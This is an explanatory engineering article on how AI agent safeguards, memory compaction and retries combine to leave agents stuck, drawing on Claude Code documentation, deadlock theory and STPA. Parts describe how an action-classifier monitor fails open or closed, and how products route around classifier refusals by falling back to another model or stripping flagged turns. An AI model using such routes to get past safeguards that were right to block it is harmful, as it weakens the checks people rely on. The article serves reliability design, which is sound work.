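# How safeguards, memory loss and retries combine to leave AI agents stuck, and how to design for recovery

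## What an agent, its safeguards and an unrecoverable state are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results to the model. Companies that sell agents add safeguards, which are mechanisms that block, pause or limit the agent to prevent harm. Examples include a classifier that screens text, a permission check, a spending cap and a required approval. The companies also manage the agent's memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at one time (its context window), and they add automatic retries, because connections drop and servers run out of capacity.

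These additions can combine to leave an agent stuck. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was writing a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line when a safety block stopped them. They reported it on Cursor's support forum (*Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*). Cursor replied that the block came from Anthropic, which supplies the model, and that the filter sometimes flags harmless messages because it covers the full chat and the codebase. Suppose the classifier behind such a filter wrongly flags one message. The product has saved that message in the session's history, so when the user tries again, it resends the whole history and the classifier flags it again. Anthropic confirms this pattern in the error reference for its own coding agent, Claude Code. A new message in the same session usually brings the same refusal, and so does closing and reopening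 the session, because the saved transcript still contains the text.

The session is lost even though every part here works as designed. Any classifier raises some false alarms, a conversation needs a history, and retrying is a sensible response to most errors. The session is in a stuck state, which is a state that a system can enter but from which no action available to a named party (agent, user or operator) restores normal service.

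### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

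The prompt for a new turn contains the messages and tool calls of all earlier turns, so anything that enters the history is sent again with every later call. OpenAI's interface lets a request refer to an earlier response instead of repeating it, but Codex does not use this option, mainly so that each request is complete in itself. The history also grows, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window. To avoid this, Codex compacts the history once it passes a set length, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.

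Claude Code runs the same kind of cycle, and Anthropic documents where the other machinery attaches. In its worked example a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports. Permission rules decide whether each tool call may run, and the developer's own code can step in at fixed points, called hooks, to block or change a call. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result of a denied call, and typically tries another approach. Caps on length and spending can end the whole run. (Anthropic counts each pass through the model as a "turn", whereas Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the final answer. The difference matters when setting a cap: a limit of two would have stopped this run before the edit.)

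| Step | Safeguards | Memory | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | Permission rules and restrictions go in as text | The history goes in, compacted if it is near the limit | A retry starts from the same history |
| Query the model | Classifiers screen the conversation; usage and spending limits can reject the request | The request must fit the context window | Claude Code retries transient failures up to 10 times, with growing pauses |
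| Receive the reply | An output filter can stop it | The product keeps the parts that arrived complete | No re-send once a tool call is complete, because the tool could run twice |
| Run the tool | Permission rules, hooks, an action classifier or a person can block it | The result joins the history | The model may request the same call again |
| Continue or stop | Caps on passes and spending | The product saves the session | Reopening the session restores the same history |

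The table includes two kinds of retry. The software itself retries a fixed number of times. The model can also retry by repeatedly requesting the same failed call, and only the caps in the last row limit this.

Anthropic warns that the summary produced by compaction may leave out specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code adds to every request. An instruction such as "do not touch the production database" restricts the model only while it is in the text that the model reads.

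Safeguards can also depend on the system they guard. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Claude Code sends the conversation to the classifier, and earlier content in it can trip a separate safety check on Anthropic's servers, which refuses the classifier's request. With no decision from the classifier, Claude Code denies the action and tells the model that the denial isn't a judgment on the action and that it should go on to other tasks. Another attempt would trip the same check. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted these refusals as genuine blocks, toward the threshold at which auto mode pauses.

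### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. Many errors never affect the user, for instance because the system overwrites the bad state before anything depends on it. When a component does fail, its failure is a fault for whatever relies on that component, and can cause further errors and failures there.

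In the case of the wrongly flagged message, the chain starts with a flaw in the classifier that stays dormant until a particular harmless sentence activates it. The classifier then fails by raising a false alarm, one of two ways a detecting mechanism can fail in the taxonomy; the other is staying silent when something is wrong. For the product, the false alarm is an external fault. The error is the saved history containing the triggering sentence. The sentence is fine as text, but it meets the definition because it is part of the state that will produce the next failure. The user sees only the failure, which is a refusal. Retrying responds to the failure but leaves the error in the history. Returning to a checkpoint from before the flagged message removes the error, and this is the first remedy Anthropic lists.

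Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is gone by the next attempt, while a persistent one remains. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a fault is not intermittent if the error recurs after recovery. This is often the only way to tell, because the symptom looks the same either way. In another Cursor thread, *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, the company called a block on a harmless prompt a false positive from the same provider's filter, said such blocks were often transient, and suggested trying again. Trying again is the right response to a passing misjudgment, but it doesn't help when the flagged sentence is in a saved history.

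Claude Code decides whether to retry based on the type of error. If a secure connection times out during setup, it tries again. If the security certificate is invalid, it reports the error at once, because the certificate will still be invalid a second later. Until version 2.1.199, it used all its retries on invalid certificates too.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) attributed 51.7% of 1,196 failure episodes to the agent's behaviour and 47.5% to external conditions. They drew the episodes from GitHub issues and pull requests across 229 repositories. The most common type, at 26.3%, was the failure of an external tool or programming interface, and 77.3% of episodes arose during iterative execution, once the agent was already acting. Their running example is a failed tool call, which needs a different repair depending on whether the model invented a wrong argument,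 the service was down, or the service returned bad data that the agent's software did not check. The percentages describe what developers report in public and don't measure how often deployed agents fail. Li and colleagues also caution that differences in what people can observe and report may shape the percentages.

### Deadlock, livelock and metastable failure

In a deadlock, each of several parts waits for another, so none can proceed. For example, a coding agent might hold a shared test environment until a reviewing agent approves its change, while the reviewing agent cannot approve anything until it has run tests in that environment. Both agents would wait forever, even though neither has crashed.

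*DPBench* (2026) measures this with a version of the dining philosophers, a textbook puzzle in which neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. When one philosopher acted at a time, four of the six agents tested had no observed deadlocks. Avoiding deadlock was much harder when the philosophers acted simultaneously. Letting the agents exchange one batch of messages just before they committed did not reduce deadlock by a statistically detectable amount, so this kind of communication does not replace a rule about who goes first.

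Livelock looks healthier from outside because the system keeps acting, but it makes no progress. For example, an agent asks a model for a plan in a fixed format, cannot parse the reply, discards the parsing error and asks again, forever. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found a retry loop of this sort in LiteRAG, an open-source project, among 68 confirmed infinite loops in 47 agent projects. All 68 occurred because no strong bound covered the repeated path. Nineteen of them could also fill the context window as messages piled up. The count covers defects in code and does not measure how often users run into them, but leaving retries unbounded seems common. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) examined 70 agent systems and found that implementations of the agent loop commonly lacked any formal bound on recovery attempts. Some retried endlessly, while others abandoned a workable plan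 because of a temporary error.

A metastable failure is a degraded state that sustains itself after the event that caused it has ended. Suppose a safety classifier shared by thousands of agents slows down for a minute. Their requests time out, and the agents retry. Even after the original problem passes, the retries keep the classifier slow, so more requests time out and more agents retry. Unlike in a deadlock, any one agent would succeed if the others stopped, but no single agent can end the failure.

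### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard can go down, time out or return unreadable output. It fails closed if the product then blocks the action the safeguard should have judged, and fails open if the product lets the action through.

Claude Code fails closed in many places. If Anthropic's servers review an action and return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it stops the turn. A company can route its staff's requests through a gateway with spending caps. If the gateway cannot read its spending records, it blocks the request. It would be failing open if it let the request through and accounted for the spending later.

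Failing closed is different from failing safe, though the two are easily confused. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and "fail-halt" if its failures only ever halt it. A blocked action is a halt, and whether it is also minor depends on what the agent was doing. A pause does little harm while the agent is drafting an email but may do a great deal when it is halfway through moving a database.

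### Unrecoverable for whom

When a conversation is too long for Claude Code's action classifier and the product cannot compact it, an interactive session asks the user to approve the action instead. An unattended run has the same fault and the same safeguard, but there is normally nobody to ask, so the action does not run.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance from maintenance by whether an external agent, such as a repairman, takes part. They add that repair is also a kind of fault tolerance if the system is defined to include the repairman. Calling a state "unrecoverable" therefore requires saying who cannot recover it. There are four grades of unrecoverable state, and each includes the parties from the grades before it.

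1. The agent cannot recover, but the user can. The wrongly flagged message belongs here in an interactive session: no retry will clear it, but the user can step back to a checkpoint or start a fresh conversation.
2. The user cannot recover, but the operator can, meaning whoever runs the product for that user, including a company's own administrator. A gateway spending cap of $0 never resets. The user stays blocked until the gateway's operator raises it.
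3. The operator cannot recover, and only an outside supplier can. Cursor told its users that it had no influence over the decisions of Anthropic's filter. It could still suggest another model, and that choice kept the case out of this grade. A product tied to one model from one supplier would have had nothing to suggest.
4. Nobody can recover, because the data or the time is gone. If a machine serving Claude Code sessions for remote control stays offline long enough, the server cleans up the environment they belonged to. The sessions end and nobody can resume them, though uncommitted work may survive in folders on the machine.

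The grade also depends on what counts as recovery. Before version 2.1.281 of Claude Code, a tool name of more than 200 characters in the history made Anthropic's servers reject every request that included the conversation. Reopening the session didn't help, and compacting the conversation failed because it required sending the conversation to the servers. Users could continue working in a new conversation, but anyone who needed the old one had to wait for Anthropic to release a version that repaired the name on loading.

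Starting a new session means losing the work accumulated in the old one. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers that Claude Code rejected even simple follow-up messages once the conversation contained something it treated as a violation, forcing them to start new sessions. The researchers were developing exploits, so the flags were not clearly mistaken, but a restart loses the same work whether a flag is right or wrong.

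A state can move up the scale as time passes, even without another fault. A user who exhausts a subscription allowance gets access back at a stated hour, and an agent that waits can normally carry on. But if a tender is due at noon and the allowance resets at three, the agent will miss the deadline, and the task will be in the fourth grade by the time access returns.

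## Mapping the system to find states with no way out

In most of the cases above, a user discovered the stuck state by landing in it. A reviewer can find many such states before release by listing the states a product can be in and the moves between them, then looking for any that can't lead to an acceptable outcome. The method has five steps.

1. List the states. A state is a combination of the facts that decide what can happen next, such as whether a freeze is on and whether a report exists. Facts that affect no rule can stay out.
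2. List the moves between states, and note which of them each safeguard forbids.
3. Add ordinary failures as moves. Wherever the product saves a file, draw one arrow for a save that works and another for a save that fails.
4. Mark the acceptable end states, such as normal service, a finished task, or a cancelled task that has lost nothing.
5. Search forwards from the starting state along every allowed move, to collect the states the system can reach. Then search backwards from the end states, to collect the states that can still get to one. Any state in the forward set that is missing from the backward set has no way out.

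Failures are easy to leave out, because design documents tend to describe what happens when each step succeeds. The forward search should follow every move, including crashes and false alarms. The backward search should follow only the moves that a named party can make or that the software reliably makes by itself, because a crash that happens to wipe out a freeze shouldn't count as a way out of it. The first round of the backward search should include the moves open to the agent, and later rounds should add the user's, the operator's and the outside supplier's in turn. The round in which a state stops being a dead end shows who can rescue it.

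### A freeze that needs a report

Suppose an agent edits a company's customer records under two safeguards. When an alarm goes off, the product tries to save an incident report. Once that attempt ends, safeguard A freezes all writes until a reviewer clears the case. Safeguard B lets the reviewer clear the case only after the report has been saved. Normally the report is saved before the freeze begins, but the save can fail, for instance because the storage service times out.

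Four states are enough to describe the system. In Normal, no case is open, and this is the only acceptable end state. A case is open in the other three. In Saving, the product is writing the report. In Reported, the report exists. In Unreported, the save has failed and there is no report.

| State | Moves with no safeguards | With A alone | With B alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (end state) | Alarm → Saving | Same | Same | Same |
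| Saving | Save works → Reported; save fails → Unreported | Same | Same | Same |
| Reported | Clear → Normal | Same | Same | Same |
| Unreported | Save again → Reported; clear → Normal | Clear → Normal | Save again → Reported | None |

With A alone, the freeze stops the product from saving the report again after a failed save, but the reviewer can still clear the case without it. With B alone, the reviewer has to wait for the report, but the product can save it on a later attempt because there is no freeze.

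With both safeguards in place, the system cannot leave the Unreported state. Reporting requires a write, the write requires clearance, and clearance requires the report. The forward search from Normal reaches all four states, while the backward search finds only Normal, Reported and Saving. A team that tested each safeguard separately against a storage failure would see both tests pass.

One fix is to exempt the incident report from the freeze, which restores the move from Unreported to Reported. But the freeze then no longer covers all writes, so anything that can write a report can write during an incident. The company can limit this by having the product, rather than the agent, write the report and send it to a store that holds nothing else. The move to Reported is still impossible while the storage is down, unless the reports have separate storage.

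Another repair is to let a second person lift the freeze without a report, which adds a move from Unreported straight to Normal. This works even during a storage outage, but some cases will close with no record of what happened, and a busy team may start to use the override routinely. It also needs somebody on call, or the map may show an exit that nobody is available to use at three in the morning.

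### Why two sound safeguards can block together

Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, gives an exact form of this check. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) treated the system under control as a generator of event sequences and asked when a supervisor can keep those sequences within a permitted set. Their survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) distinguishes controllable events, which a supervisor can prevent, from uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breakdown or a lost packet. A supervisor looks at the events so far and decides which controllable events to allow next, but it cannot force an event to happen. A safeguard that blocks actions is therefore a supervisor in this sense.

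Let *L* be the set of event sequences that can occur, *M* the set of those that end in an acceptable state, and pre(*M*) the set of beginnings of sequences in *M*. The system is nonblocking if *L* = pre(*M*), meaning that every sequence that can occur can continue to an acceptable state. A supervisor is nonblocking if the system is nonblocking under its restrictions. Safeguards A and B each meet this definition.

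When two supervisors work together, an event can occur only if both allow it. In Unreported, A allows only "clear" and B allows only "save again", so nothing is left. Ramadge and Wonham give the exact condition for avoiding this. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the completed sequences under each supervisor alone, the two together are nonblocking if and only if

pre(*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂) = pre(*M*₁) ∩ pre(*M*₂).

Two supervisors avoid conflict only if every beginning they both allow has a completion they both allow. A and B both allow the beginning "alarm, save fails", but A then allows only "clear" and B allows only "save again". No sequence with that beginning can be completed under both, so the safeguards conflict. Even simple rules can cause this problem. Masopust, in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, produces it with two tiny machines that share a single event.

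The theory also has a procedure for checking whether a third safeguard could keep the system out of Unreported. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate it with a cat and a mouse in a maze. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to get back to where they started, and the supervisor can shut every door except one. The procedure deletes the states that break a rule or cannot lead back to the start. It then deletes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads into a deleted one, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is the least restrictive supervisor that works. In the maze, for example, the supervisor shuts the mouse in if the cat leaves its room.

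For the freeze, the same procedure leaves no starting state. It first deletes Unreported. It then deletes Saving, because a failed save leads from there to Unreported and is uncontrollable. Finally, it deletes Normal, because an alarm leads from there to Saving and is also uncontrollable. No extra safeguard can therefore help while rules A and B both remain in force, so at least one of them has to be relaxed.

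Companies nevertheless have good reasons to design safeguards separately. In the survey's example of a small factory with three machines and a parts buffer, a single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions. A set of small supervisors, one for each concern, has the same effect and is much easier to build. *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham and Ramadge, 1988) gives conditions under which this separate design is possible. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) still describes separately built supervisors as "myopic", because each is built without accounting for its interaction with the rest. The resulting conflict can end in livelock or deadlock.

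A full check can take a lot of computation, because the number of combined states multiplies with every component. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combinations. Masopust shows that checking one finished map takes time proportional to its size. Checking an unrestricted number of separate components that share events is PSPACE-complete, and experts believe such problems have no efficient general solution. This should rarely be a problem for someone reviewing an agent product. Eight components with three states each have 6,561 combinations, which a short script can search at once, and Masopust cites work in which standard computers handled several practical systems of 100 million states. Listing the moves correctly is likely to take far longer than the search.

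Nonblocking is also a fairly weak property. It requires that a way out exists, but a nonblocking system can still loop forever without taking it. Ware and Malik show in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* that designing for this property alone can give undesired results. They propose labelling some events as progressive, to specify more precisely how a supervisor should complete its tasks. Limiting the backward search to moves that somebody can rely on serves a similar purpose.

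### The four conditions for deadlock

The freeze example is a deadlock. In *System Deadlocks*, Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) identified four conditions that must all hold before a deadlock can occur, which can be used as a checklist. They wrote about programs competing for tape drives and files, but noted that the same logical problem can arise elsewhere. Their example is a square of one-way streets, where cars at each corner block the cars behind them.

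In the freeze example, the freeze withholds write permission until the review grants clearance. The review withholds clearance until it receives a report, but writing the report requires write permission. Removing any one of the four conditions prevents the deadlock.

| Condition | General change that removes it | The change in the freeze example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: a task has sole control of a resource | Share the resource | Let the report through the freeze | Some writes continue during an incident |
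| Hold and wait: a task keeps what it has while waiting for more | Make each task obtain everything before it starts | Open a report file at the start of every task, and accept it as the report | Most of the files are never needed, and the report may lack detail |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource away | Allow forced release | Let a second person lift the freeze | Some cases close without a report |
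| Circular wait: each task waits for the next, in a ring | Make every task obtain resources in one fixed order | Never start the freeze until the report exists | If the save fails, writes continue during the alarm |

The original design correctly put the report before the freeze, but it didn't enforce that order when the save failed, which was the one case where it mattered. Coffman and colleagues describe a similar gap in IBM's OS/360 operating system. It acquired storage, devices and data for each job step in a fixed order, which prevented certain deadlocks between steps. But programs could also request resources through a separate queueing facility, where they could still create a circular wait. An agent product has the same gap if its workflow engine enforces an order but its tools can take locks without going through it.

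They also warn of general drawbacks to these changes. A task that obtains all its resources at once can leave some of them idle for long periods. Forced release is convenient only where the system can easily save and restore the resource's state, which is true of a processor but usually not of a half-finished database migration. Some resources, such as a file that a task is updating, cannot be shared.

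Where preventing deadlocks is impractical, a system can detect and break them. If there is only one of each resource, the system can keep a graph with an arrow from each resource a task holds to each resource it is requesting. A closed loop in the graph means a deadlock, and the system can then abort tasks until no loop remains. Aborting an agent's task may discard hours of work, so the system should consider how much each task would lose when choosing which to abort.

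The four conditions cover only deadlocks, so they miss the case of a wrongly flagged message in a saved conversation, where nothing is waiting for anything else. Searching for states with no way out finds this case too, as long as the map records whether the history contains flagged text.

### Why more safeguards can mean more stuck states

In the theory above, supervisors only remove moves. Adding a safeguard can therefore make a dangerous state unreachable, but it can also remove a way out of a state, and it can never add one. The sociologist Charles Perrow makes a broader claim about nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies in *Normal Accidents*. He argues that the usual engineering response to risk, adding warnings and safeguards, fails because complexity makes failures inevitable. In his view, the additions make the system more complex and may help create new categories of accident.

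*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the two dimensions of Perrow's theory. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. Perrow argues that a system with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that people should not build such a system if the consequences would be extremely serious.

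The freeze example has both on a small scale. A freeze with no report wouldn't appear in either safeguard's own design, and the freeze follows the failed save too quickly for anyone to step in.

The main objection is that this is too pessimistic. Dulac and colleagues accept that redundant safety devices add complexity and can even cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, and that many better remedies make a system simpler. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct mistakes. Safeguards such as lifeboats can also reduce the damage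 from an accident even if nobody predicted its cause.

The objection seems right for agent products, where removing a dependency often takes little work. Giving incident reports their own storage, outside the freeze, removes a link between A and B and adds little to the system. Perrow's theory helps in choosing where to start the map. Good candidates are components that share storage, credentials or a single reviewer, and components that act faster than a person can respond. The search is worth repeating whenever somebody adds a safeguard.

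### Finding the moves that nobody listed

The search can find only dead ends made of moves on the map. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a co-author of the reply to Perrow, developed a method that helps find the missing moves. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) represents a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which send control actions to the processes below them and receive feedback. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, is a practical guide. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, work out which system states could lead to those losses, and then look for unsafe control actions. Finally, they trace how each unsafe action could happen.

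Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or give an unsafe one. It may give a potentially safe command too early or too late. It may also stop an action too soon or continue it for too long.

The freeze in the example could fail to start during a real attack, or it could start when there is no report, which is the stuck state. It could also start too early, in the middle of the save, and cause the failure that leads to that state. A restart could lift it too soon, or it could stay on for days after everyone has agreed that the alarm was false. The table above did not include two of these moves, the early start and the restart.

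The method also looks for reasons a controller would act wrongly. The diagram of causes in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes conflicting control actions and missing communication between controllers. The example has both, since A and B impose conflicting requirements and A receives no report of whether the save worked. If A received one, the product could alert an operator before the freeze started.

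STPA also covers a kind of harm the search cannot detect. If a reviewer clears a case while an attack is still going on, the system returns to Normal, and the search counts that as a success. An analyst would catch this error by asking whether a clearance could come too early.

People often complain that STPA takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls such methods rigorous but labour-intensive, and adds that analysts who speed up the work with AI tools never analyse the tools themselves. It applies STPA to one class of these tools. The controllers in its analysis are the language model, the validators that check its output, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. One hazard it found was a report being emailed with validation errors still unresolved. This is useful evidence that the four questions suit the system around a model, but it doesn't reduce the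 work involved.

A product team can reduce the work by narrowing the scope. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI, illustrates the method with a single hazard and inverts that hazard to get the matching constraint. A team could do the same with stuck states. The hazard would be "a freeze is on and no permitted action can lift it", and the constraint would be that the system must never enter such a state. The team would then ask the four questions only about actions that block or release something.

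### The model inside the map

A language model's next action depends on all the text in its context window, so no table can list everything it might do. The map therefore covers the software around the model. It should show which tool calls the software would let through, on the assumption that the model may request any call at any time. It should treat a classifier's verdict as an uncontrollable event, with either verdict possible for any text. It should also include exits that depend on the model making a sensible choice, labeled as such.

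Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, draw the boundary in the same place. They use STPA to derive rules for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, and propose enforcing them with separate software that intercepts each tool call. They test a formal model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches all runs up to a set length. Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data when the rules were absent, and found none when they were in place. Some harmless runs could still finish under the rules, but nonblocking is stricter and requires that every run be able to finish.

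The difference matters even with their own rules. One rule requires the agent to email every attendee directly after changing an event. They also discuss a more conservative policy, which blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. Suppose a developer adopts both, and the block lasts for the rest of the run. If the agent lists the events to find a clash and then moves a meeting, it must send emails that it is not allowed to send. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and neither depends on how the model behaves.

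An agent may not take an exit even when one exists. *DPBench*, the dining philosophers experiment, gives some evidence of this. Its agents could put down their forks on any turn, so they always had a way out. With five philosophers acting at once and no messages between them, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents choosing legal moves at random deadlocked in only 13%. All five models date from 2025, and each result is based on 20 or 30 episodes.

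These percentages overstate how often agents were permanently stuck. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is held and no philosopher has two, even if one might have released a fork on the next turn. It also counts episodes in which the group runs out of time. The logs of Claude Opus 4.5 taking turns show more directly whether agents escaped. It failed in 60% of those episodes, and in the ones that ran out of time, the philosophers did almost nothing but wait and make grabs that achieved nothing, and none of them put down a fork.

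The researchers tried remedies on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added a paragraph to the prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first, which prevents the circular wait. Deadlock fell from 90% to none in 20 episodes, and the group ate about five times as many meals. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock but needed four to five times as many model calls.

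Extra memory made no detectable difference. Deadlock occurred in 90% of episodes with no memory, 85% when the agents could see the previous three steps, and 90% when they could see five. Three steps of memory plus one round of messages gave 80%. With 20 episodes in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers don't claim that memory can never help. Newer models may also do better without help. If a product's agents share locks or test environments, having them take these in a fixed order is still safer, and the software that grants the locks can enforce that order without relying on the prompt.

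## Deciding which failures to retry and how often

Retrying is the easiest response to a failure because it needs no diagnosis and no person. But it only works if something relevant changes between attempts, so a developer has to work out what could change before choosing how many retries to allow.

### Why retrying works on some failures

Jim Gray's 1985 paper *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* gave an early explanation of why retries succeed. Gray, who worked for Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant systems, conjectured that most faults left in mature software are transient. Testing and months of use remove the bugs that fail every time, because those are easy to reproduce. The remaining bugs depend on rare circumstances, such as a device failing for a moment or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. The circumstances are slightly different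 on a second attempt, so the operation usually succeeds. Gray called these bugs Heisenbugs and the ones that always recur Bohrbugs.

Gray checked the idea against the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. Each spooler process stopped as soon as it detected a fault, and a partner process retried the work. Of 132 software faults, only one recurred on the retry.

That result depends on two conditions that agents often fail to meet. First, the program must reset its state before it retries. The design Gray recommended does this by undoing all unfinished changes and rerunning the work from its original input, but an agent that resends its whole conversation keeps its old state. Second, the product must be mature. About a third of the system failures reported to Tandem were recurring problems in new products, and most agent products are new and change often.

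Failures therefore fall into four groups, according to what repetition can do.

| Kind of failure | Example | Effect of a plain retry | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | A connection drops | Usually succeeds | Retry after a short pause |
| Deterministic | The request is too long for the model | Fails the same way | Change the request |
| Carried in the history | A classifier flags a saved message | Fails whenever the product resends the history | Remove the message or return to an earlier checkpoint |
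| Overload | The provider has no spare capacity | Adds to the load | Wait, and retry less often |

An action with an unknown outcome, such as a payment request that timed out, fits none of these rows, because repeating the request could make the payment twice.

### How Claude Code sorts failures

An error code alone may not show which group a failure belongs to. Claude Code retries an HTTP 429 error ("too many requests") when it signals temporary throttling, but not when it comes from a company gateway whose spending cap has been reached. Throttling clears by itself within a short time, while the spending cap blocks requests until it resets or an administrator raises it.

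Claude Code handles some deterministic failures by changing the request before retrying. Each request sets a maximum reply length, and the server rejects the request if the conversation plus that maximum exceeds the context window. Claude Code then resends the request with a lower maximum. If no reduction can make it fit, Claude Code stops retrying and compacts the conversation. Before version 2.1.218, it could use up all its retries on reduced requests that were still too long.

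The number of retries also depends on the failure. Claude Code can retry up to ten times when a connection or server error occurs before any of the reply arrives. If a content filter stops the reply at an early stage, Claude Code resends the request once. If a reply indicates a tool call but doesn't include one, Claude Code prompts the model for it up to twice.

One or two retries are often enough. Suppose that 80% of failures of some kind are transient and that each of these has a 90% chance of clearing on any retry. The other 20% never clear. The first retry then succeeds 72% of the time. If it fails, the fault is probably permanent, and the second retry succeeds only 26% of the time. If that fails too, the third succeeds 3.5% of the time. A server outage may take several minutes to clear, so ten retries make more sense there, as long as the pauses between retries grow.

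A company can set up its own policy check on its staff's requests. If the check denies a request, Claude Code doesn't retry it with the same model or a different one, because the denial concerns the request's content, not the model. Until version 2.1.239, Claude Code could resend a denied request to a fallback model before showing the user the denial.

### Refusals that arrive as successes

When Anthropic's own classifiers refuse a request sent through its programming interface (API), the server still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A field in the reply gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. In a batch job, the refused item has the status "succeeded".

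Ordinary retry code reacts to error codes, so it ignores a refusal that arrives without one. Monitoring that counts errors misses it too, so a service could refuse a large share of its users while its dashboard shows no problem. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal as its own event, log every reply from a substitute model, and raise an alert when the gap between the two counts grows.

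According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, requests that fail input or copyright checks return a 400 error. When the model itself declines, it does so in ordinary text. A program that checks only for the "refusal" field will treat that text as a normal answer, so the agent may continue as if it had completed the step.

The product has to reset the context to stop a flagged message from causing further refusals on the same model. It can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is simple but loses all the work in the conversation, so a long-running agent should try removing or rephrasing the turn first. Removing one turn may not be enough if the flagged text came from a file, because the agent may read the file again.

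Anthropic's classifiers block requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. The wording that triggers this refusal may be in the product's standing instructions or a tool's description, and a developer can cause it by adding a "reasoning" field to a tool's input. Every session that includes the wording is at risk, so starting a new one won't help. For this category of refusal, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt and doesn't recommend a substitute model.

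Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes three more successful replies that need different handling.

- **An empty reply.** The model has judged its turn complete, often because the product added text straight after a tool's result. Sending the empty reply back won't help. The developer should fix the message structure or, as a last resort, add a new message asking the model to continue.
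- **A tool call cut off at the length limit.** The product should resend the request with a higher limit.
- **A paused turn.** Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, pause after ten rounds by default. Here the product should send the reply back unchanged, and the model picks up where it stopped.

### Falling back to another model

Another model will often answer a request that one model's classifier blocks. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area, based on the model's capabilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer. Retrying with another model is valuable because harmless work can trigger the classifiers for cyberattacks, biology, competing AI development and general harms.

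A developer can have Anthropic's servers make that attempt. The developer either names up to three substitute models in the request or chooses the default, which Anthropic selects based on the category of refusal. If the first model's classifier declines the request, the server runs it on the substitute and returns a single reply that names the model that answered. If the refusal comes partway through a streamed reply, the substitute continues from the text already sent. When the product later sends that turn back, it should leave out any calls the first model made to the product's own tools before the handover.

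The next turn would normally go to the first model again, with the flagged text still in the history. Anthropic avoids this with sticky routing, in which the server records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to it. The record lasts about an hour and is tied to the exact opening of the conversation. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort and warns that the first model may run again at any time. If that happens, the user gets the refusal unless the request also includes the fallback setting.

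That makes it important to set the fallback everywhere the product can call the model. Anthropic singles out error handlers and background workers, because a handler that resends a request without the setting leaves the requests most likely to need it unprotected. The setting also doesn't carry over to calls made inside a tool, so each subagent (a helper agent that the main one starts) needs its own.

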